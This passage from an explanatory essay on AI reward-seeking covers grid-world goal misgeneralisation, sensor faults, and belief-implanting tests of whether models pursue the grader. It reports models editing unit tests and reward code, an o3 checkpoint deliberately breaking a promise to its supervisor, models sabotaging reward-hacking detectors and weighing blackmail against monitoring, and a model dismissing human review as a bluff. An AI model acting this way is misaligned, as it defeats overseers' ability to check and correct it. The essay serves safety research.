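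An adversary that looked only for low scores would not work, because it would choose mazes where walls block off the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, typically about 80% of the levels the adversary kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary training levels. Unsolvable levels have zero regret because no policy could do better on them.

### How the method did in practice

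The comparison used three grid worlds. One had the cheese in the corner, and another had it on a dish, with "go to the dish" as the proxy. The third rewarded the mouse for opening chests with keys. Its ordinary levels had three keys for ten chests, while its distinguishing levels had ten keys for three chests. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

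Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels kept producing the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the training levels in the corner and key worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. In the corner world, every regret-based method learned the right goal at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. The strongest method, which could edit levels to make similar ones and calculated each level's best score exactly, learned the right goal in all three worlds at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

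Longer training was a poor substitute for regret-based methods. In the dish world, ordinary training at a share of 0.1% gradually corrected itself after 200 million steps, but at lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

The share of distinguishing levels needed also depended on how conspicuous the proxy was. In the dish world, the mouse's observations repeated the dish's position in six channels and gave the cheese's position in only one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues reduced the dish to one channel, the mouse often learned the right goal under ordinary training, even when the share was small. Extra channels made ordinary training much more likely to teach the wrong goal, but hardly affected the regret-based methods.

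The regret-based methods failed in several situations:

- **The adversary can't find the levels.** When distinguishing levels were very rare, some methods seldom came across any to train on. With none at all, they failed unless the adversary's edits could create new ones, for example by moving the cheese.
- **The regret estimate is wrong.** The best possible score is usually unknown, so the practical version used the highest score that the agent had ever achieved in a level. In the key world, the agent rarely opened many chests by luck when chests were scarce, so the adversary underestimated its regret in exactly the levels that mattered. The version that could edit levels then did worse than random sampling.
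- **The policy has blind spots.** Some trained mice found the cheese in most positions but missed it in a few.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) also finds that current regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem gets worse as environments grow. Its replacement estimate, combined with a new way of generating levels, consistently outperformed existing methods. The new estimate is meant to identify difficult levels, which may not be the ones that separate two goals.

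### From moved cheese to faulty cameras

All these experiments move the object and leave the reward correct. When the coin is in the middle of the level, touching it still earns 10 points and running past it earns nothing. A sensor fault makes the reward itself wrong, so these results may not apply to sensor faults. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that the reward is reliable in levels that distinguish between goals, and warn that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases.

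If a correct second check replaces the faulty reading, the two problems have the same form. The intended goal is an apricot on the plate, the proxy is the camera reading, and an episode with a covered lens is a distinguishing level. Both theorems then apply if their other assumptions hold. We can only guess whether the 1%, 2% and 10% figures carry over, because they come from small games in which the proxy was a place or an object.

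Without the second check, minimax regret would probably make matters worse. In the earlier example, placing an apricot succeeded 80% of the time, and showing the camera a picture gave a positive reading 95% of the time. For an episode in which the agent can do either, its regret is:

| Recorded reward | Regret if it places an apricot | Regret if it shows the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the camera | 0.15 | 0 |
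| Follows a correct second check | 0 | 0.80 |

If regret is measured by the camera's reward, an agent that fetches apricots has regret only in episodes where a picture is available. The adversary would therefore keep choosing those episodes, and the agent would learn to use the picture. This follows from the definition of regret, though nobody seems to have tested it with a faulty sensor.

Occasional mistakes by the second check could also mislead the adversary. Suppose the check wrongly approves 1% of failures, and the room contains no apricots. After 100 attempts, there is a 63% chance that it has approved at least one failure. After a wrong approval, a method that records the highest score in each level will treat the room as winnable and keep sending the agent back to it.

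Faults that the agent can't perceive cause a different problem. Suppose the agent can't tell a real apricot from a wax one and may place only one of them. An agent that knew which was real would score 1, but this one can only guess, so it scores 0.5 on average and its regret is at least 0.5 whatever it does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that unavoidable regret weakens the guarantee, because the agent has no incentive to improve on levels where its regret is smaller. In this example, the guarantee could weaken by as much as 0.5. They point to a refined version of the rule that can deal with this, but it is simpler to give the agent a way to detect the fault.

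### How often faults should occur

When the designers correct the reward, faults must be common enough for the right behaviour to increase the agent's average reward. Suppose the button sometimes clicks over an empty plate. The agent can stop at the click, or it can first feel the plate and fetch an apricot if the plate is empty. Feeling the plate reduces the reward by 0.01 in every episode and adds 0.80 when the click is false, so it increases average reward only if false clicks occur in more than 0.01 / 0.80 = 1.25% of episodes. If feeling the plate reduced the reward by 0.08, the threshold would be 10%. The required frequency therefore depends on the sensor, and designers would have to find the threshold by experiment.

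When the designers record the faulty reading, there is instead an upper limit on how common faults can be, because learning goes in the right direction only while J = 1 − FP − FN, the quantity from Rad and colleagues, stays positive. Faults that reverse the reading without the agent seeing them must therefore occur in fewer than half of all episodes. If the faults instead make the reading always positive, J is 1 minus the share of faulty episodes, so learning slows but continues.

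These limits do not protect an agent that can see the fault, because it can learn one behaviour for a clear lens and another for a covered one. Among the covered episodes alone, J is 0 if the reading is stuck at positive and −1 if it is reversed, however rare those episodes are. If visible faults are made rarer, the agent learns the same wrong lesson more slowly.

Studies of language models suggest that the pattern of errors matters as well as their number. In one study reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, reversing the rewards for whole groups of answers to the same question lowered validation reward by less than 2 points, even when up to 15% of groups were affected. Reversing only 10% of individual answers, scattered across groups, lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Rad and colleagues found that wrongly granted rewards did more damage than wrongly withheld ones. At J = 0.3, models scored 14.6 when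 most errors were wrong acceptances and 16.0 when most were wrong rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors. If designers have to leave some faulty rewards uncorrected, a sensor that misses apricots is therefore probably safer than one that registers apricots that aren't there.

Second checks may also achieve more if designers choose where to use them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of models that trained on their own majority answers, a method that can collapse. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse when the experimenters targeted those problems, but not when they picked them at random. By analogy, designers could concentrate their checks on episodes in which faking is easy, as long as the agent can't tell which episodes they will check.

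### Early or late

None of these experiments compares early faults with late ones. Ordinary training included the distinguishing levels throughout, and the regret-based methods chose levels according to how the agent was doing. Any argument for a particular order is therefore an inference from how updates work.

Rad and colleagues derive a formula for how fast the probability p of one kind of behaviour changes when a model has two to choose from:

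rate of change of p = η · p² · (1 − p)² · (advantage over the alternative)

Here η is the learning rate and the advantage is measured on the algorithm's normalised scale. When p is small, the rate depends mainly on p², so rare behaviour spreads very slowly even if it earns more. By this formula, behaviour that starts at 0.1% takes about nine times as long to reach 50% as behaviour that starts at 1%.

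This is a reason to start corrected faults early. Late in training, an agent that pursues the camera reading may almost never fetch an apricot when the lens is covered, so the correct reward has little behavior to strengthen. Earlier in training, the agent still tries both fetching apricots and pursuing the reading.

It is also a reason to switch Q off late. By then, the corrected rewards may have made faking so rare that the uncorrected ones take a long time to make it common again. But the formula describes a fake that the agent already knows. When the designers add the wire, the agent's initial chance of touching it depends on whether what it learned about photographs and wax carries over, which is what the proposal is meant to test.

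Uncorrected faults are also riskier early in training because the model earns less from doing the task properly. If the picture fools the camera only half as often as before, showing it earns 0.475 on average. A model that places apricots successfully 20% of the time earns more by showing the picture, but once its success rate reaches 80%, it earns more by placing the apricot. This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that a model did not learn to exploit a faulty grader that rewarded the trigger only half the time. It also fits Gupta and Joshi's report that models able to alter their own grader did so most readily when legitimate reward was scarce.

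These arguments suggest introducing corrected faults once the agent can notice them, and avoiding uncorrected ones at least until it is good at the task. Turner's advice to keep the button away until the agent can predict what pressing it would do also favours some delay. A compromise would be to start with faults the agent can see but can't cause, such as a designer covering the lens, and later add those it can cause.

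### What switching off Q would have to show

The designers need to separate what the agent learned before they switched Q off from what it learns afterwards. They could do this with two copies of the agent. One copy is tested with the wire available but gets no updates, so its first choices show whether the earlier lesson carried over. The other continues to train without Q, which shows whether the lesson lasts when faking is rewarded. If only the second copy starts to use the wire, it probably learned to do so from the uncorrected reward.

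After 300 independent test episodes with no fakes, the designers can be 95% confident only that the agent fakes less than about 1% of the time. By the formula above, the difference between a rate of 1% and one of 0.1% is large for the copy that continues to train. Ruling out rates of 0.1% or more takes about 3,000 episodes with no fakes.

The agent must also know that the wire works and is easier than fetching an apricot. Otherwise it may leave the wire alone out of ignorance. If agents trained without Q readily use the wire and agents trained with Q don't, Q probably made the difference. If neither group uses it, we learn nothing about Q. Without such a comparison, a result can be misleading, as with the 59% success rate in CoinRun. Yudkowsky's requirement about apricots applies too, since an agent that avoids every new option will also avoid the wire.

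His doubt about the proposal calls for a separate test, in which somebody else interferes. The designers leave the plate empty and cover the lens with a photograph in an episode where the agent can feel the plate. With Q off, three kinds of agent would behave as follows:

| The agent | When it could use the wire | When a designer has covered the lens |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues the apricot | Fetches an apricot | Fetches an apricot |
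| Pursues the camera reading, but has learned not to tamper | Fetches an apricot | Does nothing |
| Pursues the recorded reward | Uses the wire | Does nothing |

The wire alone can't distinguish the first two agents. Yudkowsky worries that his staged training would produce the second agent, which the covered lens would reveal if the agent did not recognise the test.

One trained agent would not be enough, either. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports on more than 1,000 agents trained in a simplified maze and tested there on a choice between an object of the familiar colour and one of the familiar shape. Changing only the random seed used in training could change which one an agent preferred, and some unusual preferences appeared in only about one agent in 500. If staged training went wrong that rarely, designers would need to train about 1,500 agents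 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and training ten would give them only about a 2% chance.

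## Testing which goal a trained agent has learned

Whatever order the training follows, the designers still have to find out which goal the finished agent pursues. Experimenters have tested this in small agents by moving objects around a maze, and in language models by changing what the model believes about its grader.

### Two agents in a maze

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya et al., 2020) gives a simple example. An agent walks up the stem of a T-shaped maze and turns left or right. A pill at the end of one arm gives reward, and the episode finishes when the agent reaches the end of either arm. The floor is either grass or sand.

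Agent A trained only in mazes where the floor matched the position of the pill, with one type of floor when the pill was on the left and the other when it was on the right. Agent B trained on all four combinations. The experimenters then watched both agents in mazes where floor and pill matched, and afterwards set the pill or the floor themselves. These are the probabilities that each agent turned left:

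| Situation | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| The pill is on the left in an ordinary maze | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| The experimenters put the pill on the left, whatever the floor | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| The experimenters lay the floor that went with "left", wherever the pill is | 0.996 | 0.515 |

In ordinary mazes the two agents behave the same. When the experimenters place the pill without regard to the floor, agent B still finds it, while agent A follows the floor and reaches the pill only about half the time.

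Moving the pill showed that agent A wasn't pursuing it, but didn't reveal what the agent was pursuing instead. Déletang and colleagues warn that finding the feature responsible can be much harder than discovering the problem. They knew to test the floor because they had built the correlation into the training mazes.

### When an agent intends an outcome

The maze test shows what influences a choice. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines what it means for an agent to bring about an outcome intentionally. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would remove its reason for acting. In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.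 He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

To make this exact, let π be the policy the agent chose, π′ an alternative, and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intended Y if, for some alternative π′:

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′, with Y fixed as it would have turned out under π

No smaller set of outcomes may satisfy the same condition. This requirement excludes side effects such as the car. An agent can still have several reasons at once. Alice might give to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, even if no single benefit would be enough to make her give. The full definition also excludes lucky outcomes that the agent could not have influenced.

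A sensor fault is a way to guarantee one outcome without the others. Suppose that the log simply copies the button, and that the apricot agent knows what the designers have arranged:

| The agent pursues | An apricot will be on the plate anyway | The button will click anyway | The log will store 1 anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| The apricot | Does nothing | Fetches an apricot | Fetches an apricot |
| The camera reading | Does nothing | Does nothing | Fetches an apricot |
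| The recorded reward | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |

All three agents intend to put an apricot on the plate, though two of them need it there as a means to something else. Ward and colleagues want their definition of intention to include means. For example, a robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans, run the machine and avoid being switched off before it has finished. Showing that an agent intended an outcome therefore doesn't show that the outcome is its final goal.

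An observer usually can't see an agent's utility or beliefs, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version. The observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent would choose the best policy after any intervention and would switch policies only when it gains from switching. The proof also requires that the observer share the agent's causal model and be able to make enough interventions.

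The coin game from the previous section illustrates the method. The agent that had learned to run to the end of the level kept doing so even with a coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in varied places stopped heading for the end when a coin was in front of it. Strictly, the observer should also test every minimal set of outcomes that includes the coin, but Ward and colleagues consider this infeasible.

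They also tried the behavioural test on GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and the model told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. This suggests that it had intended to get the user medical help.

The test gave a misleading result in another case. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that naming it made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. Under either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how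 to make the explosive.

### Changing beliefs about the grader

Testing a language model requires an intervention with fewer side effects. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, developed one in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They change what the model believes the grader rewards, without changing the grader itself.

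One definition of reward-seeking is the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can earn high rewards without being reward-seeking if it has no concept of a grader. The tendency may also vary with the task. For example, a model might think about graders when it writes code but not when it chats.

One alternative is to read the model's written reasoning. Two versions of OpenAI's o3 model wrote about satisfying a grader in about 30% of transcripts from tests designed to bring out reward-seeking. But models can act on beliefs they never write down, and their reasoning often doesn't lead clearly to what they do. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's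 reasoning mentioned grading.

Instead, they use synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented documents until it treats a false claim as true. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers write several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, for instance one where OpenAI's automatic code grader prefers a certain style of Python.
2. A language model breaks this description down into individual facts.
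3. The same language model expands the facts into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
4. The researchers train the model they want to test to predict the text of these documents, much as in its original pretraining.

The documents describe only what the grader rewards and don't specify how the model should respond. They never show an AI system following the grader's preference, because the tested model might simply copy that behavior.

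In early experiments, models could answer questions about the implanted facts but often didn't use them when writing code. Højmark and colleagues therefore dropped two parts of the standard recipe that keep such facts from coming up where they aren't relevant: a tag at the start of each document and ordinary text mixed into the training data.

### Why one belief is not enough

At first, the researchers changed only one belief at a time. They had trained several models to please a known party, such as OpenAI's leadership, and tested whether the method could identify that party. It couldn't, because each model's behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described.

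The models' reasoning showed why. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents about a fictional European law requiring list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python. It concluded that the leadership would want the company to comply with the law, so it wrote list comprehensions.

Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. It may partly be a side effect of the finetuning, but it can also be sensible. If a grader rewards list comprehensions, users may well want them too. A model that follows the grader's preference might therefore be trying to serve the user or to satisfy the grader. Similarly, a rise in apricots on the plate fits both "pursues the apricot" and "pursues the camera reading".

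To test whether a model follows the grader or the user, the researchers finetune two copies of it on documents that give the two conflicting preferences. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then do the same programming tasks. If the model follows the grader, each copy will write in the style its grader prefers, and serving the user can't explain that choice because users prefer the other style.

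The measure compares how often the two copies use a style f:

gap = logit(rate of f when the grader prefers f) − logit(rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite)

Here logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. In both cases the other party's preference is the opposite of the grader's. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference, and a negative gap means it follows the other party's.

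Odds make it easier to compare styles that a model uses often with ones it rarely uses. A rise from 50% to 54% adds 0.16 to the log-odds, while a rise from 1% to 5% adds 1.65, because the odds are then about five times as high. The researchers add one imaginary answer in each style before computing the rate, to avoid infinite values at 0% and 100%.

The three style choices are comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and code that handles errors gracefully or fails immediately. None of these choices affects whether a program is correct. The alternatives to the grader are the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership, and the fictional European law, which serves as a control because it should matter least to a model writing code.

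### Models with planted goals

To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues needed models whose goals they already knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they instructed the model to serve the chosen party and kept the transcripts in which it did so. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning in these transcripts as if it wanted to please that party for its own sake, and trained it on the rewritten transcripts.

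On short Python problems, the method identified the right party for all three models. For example, the two copies of the grader-pleasing model differed by 81 percentage points in their use of comprehensions when the grader's preference conflicted with the users'. The grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models also gave the expected result on three other programming tests.

By contrast, the user-pleasing model's average gap slightly favoured the grader on all three of those tests when users and the grader disagreed. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader, and its earlier training had taught it to rank OpenAI's policies above users' requests. The user-pleasing goal was also the least firmly established of the three. When asked directly, the model named users as its priority 82% of the time, while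 the other two named their intended party at least 94% of the time.

The user-pleasing model had moved toward users on all four tests compared with the original model, so the method detected the direction of the change. But an auditor who knew nothing about the training would have concluded from three of the four results that the model preferred the grader. The change in the gap from one version of a model to another is more trustworthy than the gap measured in a single version.

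The finetuning also weakened the planted goals. On a separate test, the three models acted for their own party in 67% to 72% of cases before training on the documents, and in 37% to 46% afterward. They still acted for that party about three times as often as for either of the other two parties.

### The o3 checkpoints

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from a reinforcement learning run that trained o3 for capabilities. None had received safety training. The researchers finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of parties, every style and both directions, and tested the copies on 14 programming tasks.

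Averaged over the tasks, the grader's advantage over each other party grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. Gaps between the other parties changed much less. The trend was clear on short Python problems but less consistent elsewhere. On one task that combined programming with an ethical dilemma, the researchers estimated only a 17% probability that the grader's advantage over users had grown.

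Coding style is harmless, so they ran a similar experiment on honesty. In a test called Broken Promises, the model can finish a programming task only with a restricted editing tool. To get the necessary permission, it has to promise its supervisor that it will never use the tool. It can then keep the promise and fail, or break it and finish. These are the rates at which the finetuned checkpoints broke the promise:

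| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure, then reasoned that the grader would run the unit tests and fail it if they didn't pass. It described its plan as "explicit deception", made the promise and broke it. The researchers chose this transcript for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way.

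The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before the finetuning, so the 87% rate afterwards doesn't mean that the documents made it dishonest. When it was finetuned to believe that the grader rewarded honesty, it almost stopped breaking the promise, even though the leadership now wanted the task finished. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting point. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty had an effect of its own.

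The documents described situations similar to the test, which may have made the beliefs unusually easy to apply. But in another test, where the model had to decide whether to falsify a safety report, the difference was similarly large for the late checkpoint and again small for the early one.

### Other explanations for the trend

The late checkpoint might just be better at using what it learned from the documents. All four checkpoints answered direct questions about the grader's preference almost perfectly, but later ones mentioned it more often while they worked. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7% for each opponent of the grader. This evidence is weaker than that probability suggests, because on the ten tasks added for o3 the filter kept at most 1.1%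 of the early checkpoint's answers. The trend also held when they compared answers with reasoning of similar length and when they used percentages instead of log-odds.

A harder problem is that the checkpoints' reasoning on the four original tasks almost never mentioned what users, leadership or the law preferred, and referred to the grader's preference far more often. In one published transcript, the late checkpoint recalls which quotation marks the grader prefers but not that the leadership prefers the opposite. A model that doesn't recall the leadership's preference isn't overriding it. The model might even assume that everyone wants what the grader wants, which is the belief transfer that the paired design was supposed to rule out.

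The model could have considered the other preference without writing it down, and in the honesty test it sometimes discussed both sides openly. Even so, the coding results are better evidence that the model became more responsive to the grader than that it knowingly chose the grader over its developers.

### Telling the model directly

Stating the conflicting preferences in the prompt would take much less effort, and Højmark and colleagues tried this too. The method worked on models instructed to favour one party, and it showed both the early and the late o3 checkpoints leaning toward the grader, but it didn't show the same trend. When the preferences appeared in the system or developer instructions, which carry more authority than a user's message, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. When they appeared in the user's message, the late checkpoint favoured the grader over users more strongly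 than the early one did, but not over the leadership.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) suggests that the models recognised the prompts as tests. With a newer model, GPT-5.5, adding one line that hinted at a hidden catch changed gaps of 19 and 40 points in the grader's favour into gaps of 9 and 5 points against it. The paper concludes that such experiments are "bound to fail" as a reliable measurement.

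The argument against prompting is partly circular. Højmark and colleagues expected reward-seeking to grow during training, and one reason they judge the prompts to have failed is that the results didn't show this growth. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would have reduced its gaps whatever its goals. The instability of GPT-5.5's results is the stronger reason to distrust the prompts, because it doesn't depend on expecting reward-seeking to grow.

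### Models that learned to cheat

Two further models came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the unit tests. Both models learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problem. In the terms used earlier, the agent could cause a sensor fault, and the training recorded the faulty reading.

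Højmark and colleagues gave these models the same documents as before, which never mentioned editing tests. They measured how far the use of comprehensions on short Python problems followed the grader's preference, averaged over the grader's three opponents:

| Model | Original | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

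Redwood's researchers had observed that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat faster and reasoned about reward more openly than Kimi K2.5, which fits the difference between the two rows. The result also suggests that gpt-oss-120b learned more than a trick with test files, because choosing a coding style to suit the grader is a different behaviour. But on the Broken Promises task, Kimi K2.5's gaps were uncertain and sometimes negative, partly because the model almost never used one of the styles.

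### How far to trust a result

Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents and training settings many times before the method worked reliably, so a gap near zero in a new model is hard to interpret. The model might not be reward-seeking, or it might have failed to recall the documents during the task. Asking the model about the documents doesn't show which is true, because models that answered correctly still often ignored the facts while they worked.

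The goal that researchers are trying to measure can also affect recall. The leadership-pleasing model correctly reported the European law's preference only 27% of the time when its training documents also described the leadership's conflicting preference. When trained only on the documents about the law, it answered correctly every time. In some of its answers, the model recalled both preferences and then gave the one that would please the leadership.

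The conclusions are about the model before finetuning, and any finetuning changes the model. The documents are meant to change only one set of beliefs, but the researchers didn't compare the models before and after on a broad range of unrelated tasks. Some documents could also be more convincing than others, which could favour one party. This could distort the result for a single model, but is less likely to explain a change between checkpoints trained on the same documents.

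A capable model might also notice that someone has planted the belief. The researchers searched about 80,000 transcripts for signs of this and found one, in which a model wrote that the information about grading might be a "red herring". Such a search can't find doubts that a model doesn't write down, and future models may be more suspicious.

The evidence on training also comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. Like placing the photograph over the lens, the method doesn't separate S from R. A model whose goal is the grader's approval and a model whose goal is a high number in the log would both write whatever code they believed the grader preferred. To tell them apart, the researchers could add documents in which the number in the log doesn't depend on the grader's verdict.

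### Different goals related to reward

"Pursues reward" can itself mean several things. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses its title for AI systems that pursue whatever leads training and deployment to favour them, and distinguishes several kinds:

- **Reward on the episode.** The agent wants a high reward for the current episode, however it gets it.
- **Return on the action.** The agent wants each action to earn as much as possible from that point on. The return at step t is Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor.
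- **Influence in deployment.** The agent wants to be the one that developers put to work, and will give up reward for this if necessary.
- **Relative reward.** The agent wants to score higher than other attempts at the same task. GRPO's comparison of each answer with its group could encourage this.
- **Looking good.** The agent wants the developers never to notice anything that would make them want to fix it.

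In most language-model training, the only reward comes at the end of the episode. Every action's return then equals the episode's reward, so an agent that pursues reward on the episode behaves just like one that pursues return on the action. Their behavior could differ if, at the last step, they had the chance to raise the reward already stored for an earlier step, which would increase the episode's total reward but not the return on the last action.

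Redwood Research also describes an assistant that wants to help its user but believes that users want whatever earns reward. The paired documents could distinguish this assistant from a reward-seeker, because they describe the user as wanting the opposite of what earns reward. If the assistant believes them, it should do what the user wants.

These tests would not distinguish a terminal reward-seeker, which values the grader's approval for its own sake, from an instrumental one, which wants approval as a means to something else. For example, a model might please the grader so that its developers don't modify it, in order to protect some other goal. Both kinds would change their behaviour if their beliefs about the grader's preferences changed, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. The difference matters because an instrumental reward-seeker has no reason to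 please a grader that has lost its power over the model.

To tell the two apart, experimenters would have to change the model's beliefs about what approval leads to. An instrumental reward-seeker should lose interest in the grader's verdict once it believes that the verdict no longer affects whether anyone will modify or deploy it, while a terminal reward-seeker should still want a good verdict. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

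### Honest tests

Redwood Research proposes another approach, which it calls an honest test. Developers truthfully offer the AI full control over its weights and training process inside an isolated container, then see whether it sets its own reward to the maximum. This resembles the choice between getting reward and completing the task in Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. The AI also knows that developers may not deploy it if it misbehaves.

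| The AI pursues | What it should do if it believes the offer |
|---|---|
| The task that the developers intended | Leave the reward alone |
| Reward on the episode | Take the reward, since later consequences don't matter to it |
| Influence in deployment | Leave the reward alone, so that developers keep using it |
| A long-term goal that the developers don't share | Leave the reward alone, for the same reason |

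If the AI takes the reward, the developers have strong evidence that something is wrong. If it doesn't, they have evidence against a simple reward-seeker but can't tell a well-behaved AI from one that is hiding its goal. Redwood Research considers hidden goals more dangerous, so the test is least informative where a mistake would do the most harm. An AI's real goals will probably be mixed, but one that mainly wants reward should take it even if it also has a slight interest in long-term power.

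The AI must also believe the offer, and it has good reasons not to, because developers could interrupt it as soon as it touched its reward and then train it to behave differently. Developers could try to build a reputation for honesty or train the AI to be more trusting, but Redwood Research isn't confident that either would work.

A dispute about o3 shows that the results can be hard to interpret. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test in which the model must give a number and the prompt contains a hint that an odd number will earn reward, contrary to the user's instruction. A late checkpoint of o3 followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint or the released version. It ignored the hint when "reward" was replaced with "cost" or "loss". It sometimes gave an odd number even after being told that this would be misaligned and unwanted, or that a human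 would review its reasoning.

One commenter sees this as something like an honest test, because an AI that wanted to be deployed, or that had a secret long-term goal, would be foolish to misbehave so openly for a trivial reward. The commenter concludes that the model is probably pursuing reward on the episode.

Nobody can yet tell which goal the model has learned. It often reasoned that it wouldn't be caught, that the developers secretly wanted the odd number, or that the threat of human review was a bluff. It had also received no safety training, so it had little reason to think that open misbehaviour would have bad consequences for it. Even a model with a long-term goal might correctly expect developers to deploy it despite its misbehaviour.

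This reply is convincing about the kind of reward-seeking involved. The behaviour is good evidence that the late checkpoint cared about the hint, but for the test to show why, the model must understand the offer, believe it and expect to lose something by accepting.

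## Whether the interventions teach tampering

A sensor fault could teach an agent the very behaviour that designers want to detect. Reward tampering means obtaining reward by interfering with the process that produces it, for instance by holding a photograph up to the camera or overwriting the log. Faults could lead an agent to tamper by three routes:

- The agent exploits the fault and receives a high recorded reward, so the update strengthens what it did.
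- The fault draws the agent's attention to the sensor. An agent that has only seen a working camera may never consider the camera at all, whereas one that has seen it fail knows that something can influence it.
- The designers penalise the exploits they notice, and the agent learns to use only the ones they don't.

Most of the evidence comes from studies of reward hacking, a broader term for scoring well without doing the intended task. None of these studies introduced faults to identify a goal. Most left the same flaw in the grader throughout training and recorded the faulty reading, so their results apply most directly to uncorrected faults.

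### When exploiting a fault pays

The best-known early experiment is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then tested it on a task that wasn't in the training, where it could edit the code that calculated its reward. It did this in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in seven of those it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A model without this training never edited its reward code in 100,000 attempts. When the researchers retrained the model not to game the early tasks, it tampered less often but didn't stop.

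A rate of 0.14% is low, and the researchers had arranged the tasks to lead up to tampering. But no update had rewarded the model for editing its reward, so the comparison suggests that a habit of exploiting minor flaws can carry over to exploiting more serious ones.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found a broader effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training whose graders accepted the cheating. The model learned to cheat and also developed emergent misalignment, meaning that it began to behave badly in unrelated situations. For example, it reasoned about harmful goals and cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.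 A second check also detects cheating, so an agent that has learned to exploit one sensor may go on to undermine the check.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect with the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B. They took 103 programming problems and made the tests wrong, so that a model could pass only by exploiting them. The prompt hinted at how to do this. As a control, they trained other copies on a version with the weaknesses patched. They scored every model on ten measures of misalignment, including whether it would use blackmail to stop a company from installing an AI monitoring system. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, and it didn't rise in runs where they never learned to.

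The size of the effect varies. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes a similar attempt at reproduction at the UK AI Security Institute, in which the models showed low rates of misalignment on all but one test.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) describes simpler exploits. It adapts the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games from 2017, for language models. Some of the games have both an observed reward that the agent receives and a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. In Boat Race, the designers want the agent to complete laps, and the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. It can also earn reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow.

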